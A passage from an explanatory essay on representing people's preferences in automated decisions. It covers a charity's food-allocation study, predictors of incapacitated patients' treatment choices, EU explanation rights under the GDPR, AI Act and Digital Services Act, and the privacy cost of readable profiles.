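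One staff member resolved the same conflict the other way and chose the learned model. Comparing pairs had reminded her of real deliveries, so she focused on practical matters such as travel time, whereas writing rules had led her to focus on poverty and income. The rules appealed to her as an ideal, but she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

The comparison was biased in favour of the learned weights because many participants had updated the learned model more recently, and the accuracy test used the same kind of question that had trained it. Lee and colleagues also warn that the sample is too small for general claims about accuracy. More importantly for the accountability argument, both models were explicit, with visible weights on named factors, so the study does not show whether participants would have accepted a network that nobody could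 read.

The study suggests that people can take responsibility for preferences a program has inferred from their choices. Participants felt equally accountable for both models. But they had inspected the learned weights first, and four rejected them. With an unreadable model, those four could have judged only its predictions, and might have let it represent them.

### Combining many people's preferences

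To allocate a donation, the system has each person's model rank all the possible recipients, then combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose one model ranks the recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. B wins with three points, while A has two and C has one.

If C is closed that day, the rankings become A, B and B, A, and the two recipients tie. Neither person's preferences have changed, and C had no chance of winning. So even if every individual model is explicit, the group's trade-off between A and B can depend on which other recipients are available. The organisation can still explain the result by showing the votes. Lee and colleagues built an interface that shows dispatchers the twelve highest-ranked recipients, the points each received and how each group of participants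 ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice, which nearly all participants welcomed.

Someone also has to decide how much each vote counts. On average, participants gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The researchers gave no vote to the people who eat the food, because they generally knew little about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. This illustrates the worry about false authority, since a system can publish every weight and vote and still leave out the people it affects most.

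The models did expose disagreements that had been hard to see. Staff discovered that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. The volunteers' models also varied a good deal, though staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to the factors she considered most important, such as poverty. Her loss of trust was a drawback of openness for the charity, but for her, accountability had worked as it should, because she had learned something true about the people making the decisions.

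In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the combined system sent food to areas with a median poverty rate of 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for the human dispatchers. The half of the recipients that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5 per cent. The median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The system improved on overworked dispatchers, but the researchers did not test a learned policy without explicit preferences, so the results do not show whether those preferences were necessary for the improvement.

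### Patients who cannot speak

An unconscious patient cannot inspect or reject a model of their preferences. Some people prepare for this with an *advance directive*, a document that states which treatments they would want or refuse. It is an explicit representation of preferences that doctors can read and quote, and the patient can change it while they are still able to decide.

Most people never write an advance directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Suppose a woman writes at 60 that she does not want to live on a ventilator, because she fears permanent dependence. At 68 she has pneumonia and would probably need a ventilator for a week. Read literally, her sentence applies, but she may never have meant it to cover temporary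 use.

When there is no usable directive, a *surrogate*, usually a relative, has to decide. In many countries the surrogate must use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that others ought to act accordingly. Surrogates often get the factual question wrong. A 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz and others found that they predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

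In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical *patient preference predictor* to improve on this. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values, experience and the treatments they would want in various situations. For an unconscious patient, the predictor would estimate what similar people preferred. Critics object that the prediction rests on characteristics like age or race rather than the patient's own values.

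In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a system, the P4, that predicts what an individual patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), a critique of the idea, describes it as a language model fine-tuned on the patient's digital footprint, such as their social media posts. Earp and colleagues, who returned to the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), point out that surrogates may agonise over having sole responsibility for the decision. A predictor could ease that burden, but a relative or doctor still has to answer for the result.

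Researchers can test a predictor's accuracy only on people who are able to answer. They ask these people about hypothetical treatments, hide the answers from the predictor and count how often it predicts them correctly. A high score can mislead. If 80 per cent of people would refuse a certain treatment, a predictor that always outputs "refuse" is right 80 per cent of the time and wrong about every patient who would have accepted. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for people with uncommon preferences, who need a personal predictor most. The test also can't show that a healthy person would give the same answer when actually ill.

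Even perfectly accurate predictions would not settle whether doctors should treat a predicted refusal like a written one. Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, would both have refused an operation. Anna wrote this down, while Ben never thought about it, but a model trained on his emails correctly predicts that he would have refused. Someone who accepts substituted judgement will say that the doctors should treat both patients the same way, because each would have made the same decision. On this view, a correct prediction respects the values Ben lived by, even though he never applied them to this operation.

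Suppose Anna had quietly changed her mind and never revised her directive. Doctors who followed it would have made a mistake, but they would have done what she asked, and she had the chance to ask for something else. If the prediction about Ben is wrong, the doctors cannot point to any decision he made. Unlike a directive, even an accurate prediction is evidence about the patient rather than an instruction from the patient. It may still be the best thing available, and it is better to act on a good prediction than on a relative's poor guess.

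Ben could have closed most of this gap by writing, "If I can't decide, let my sister consult a model trained on my emails." He would then have authorised the method without having to foresee the operation. His sister would still need reasons she could check. A model that only outputs "refuse" does not provide them, and reasons it writes afterwards may not be the ones that produced the prediction. The system would be more useful to her if it found the passages in which Ben had discussed illness, independence and pain, and showed her those alongside the prediction.

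### What European law requires

Three EU laws directly concern explanations and controls for automated decisions. As of December 2026, none of the provisions below requires an explicit representation of preferences.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the oldest of these laws. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15, which the EU's Court of Justice applied in 2025, gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In November of that year, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22.

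The Court explained the right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the operator had used.

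The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

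The ruling therefore does not favour explicit weights as such. A company with a readable formula still has to explain it, and a company with a neural network may be able to comply by testing how the result changes with the data. In either case, the explanation must accurately describe how the system reaches its result. "Equal weighting" was a readable description of how the data counted, but it was useless to the customer if the actual assessment worked differently.

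Article 22 covers more than fully automated refusals. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A train booking, though, would rarely have effects serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

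Article 86 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit and access to public services. If a decision that relies on such a system significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer. Article 86 does not require the software to store preferences in any particular form.

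This right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, although a court could interpret the dates differently. The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date and postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in question. The amended *Article 113* lists the same exceptions. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are among those postponed.

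Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state the systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

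| Provision | What the organisation must provide | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data | Explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Control |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters, and access to any ranking options on offer | General explanation and control |
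| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | An option without profiling | Control |

Article 27 comes closest to requiring explicit weights, because platforms have to give reasons for the relative importance of their criteria. But these criteria describe how the platform ranks content and need not represent what the user wants. A platform that ranks posts with a neural network can list "predicted chance that you will reply" as its main criterion without storing any readable preferences. Under Article 38, users can also avoid having a system infer their preferences at all.

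### The privacy cost of a readable profile

A profile that is easy to read helps with accountability, but it also exposes personal information to anyone who gets access to it. Suppose a booking assistant has stored the sentence "Avoids stairs since her knee operation, and prefers an empty carriage because of panic attacks." The traveller can check and correct it in seconds, but a thief, an employer or a relative who borrows her phone can read it just as quickly. A stored value of 20 euros an hour would reveal much less, so written profiles carry a greater privacy risk than numerical weights.

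Data protection law covers inferred preferences as well as stated ones. The GDPR's definition of profiling explicitly includes analysing or predicting personal preferences. In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the CJEU noted that the regulation also covers personal data a company generates itself. It added that people need access to their data to exercise other rights, including having it corrected or erased. A readable profile makes these rights easier to use, because people have to know that an inference exists before they can object to it.

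A system can contain information about a person's preferences without representing them explicitly. A network trained on a traveller's bookings may favour stations with lifts, and someone who tests it on enough timetables could discover this. The company running the network may also still hold the bookings. A thief would find the preference harder to read than a written record, but the traveller would also find it harder to notice, and deleting it can require retraining the network.

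Deleting the sentence that says the traveller avoids stairs is easy, but if the assistant keeps the old bookings, it can infer the same thing next month and write the sentence again. To prevent this, the designer has to delete the bookings or store an instruction not to draw that conclusion, and the instruction reveals almost as much as the sentence did.

A personal predictor of medical preferences needs much more data than an advance directive. A directive can fit on one page and contain only what the patient chose to include. A predictor trained on the patient's emails and social media posts also uses remarks made in private or in anger, and messages from friends who never agreed to help train a model.

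Designers can limit the exposure by keeping the profile on the traveller's device and storing instructions for the assistant without the reasons for them. "Book step-free routes" is enough for most trips and does not mention an operation. Without the reason, however, the assistant cannot infer that the traveller will probably manage stairs again in three months. It could attach an expiry date to the instruction and ask her then whether it still applies.
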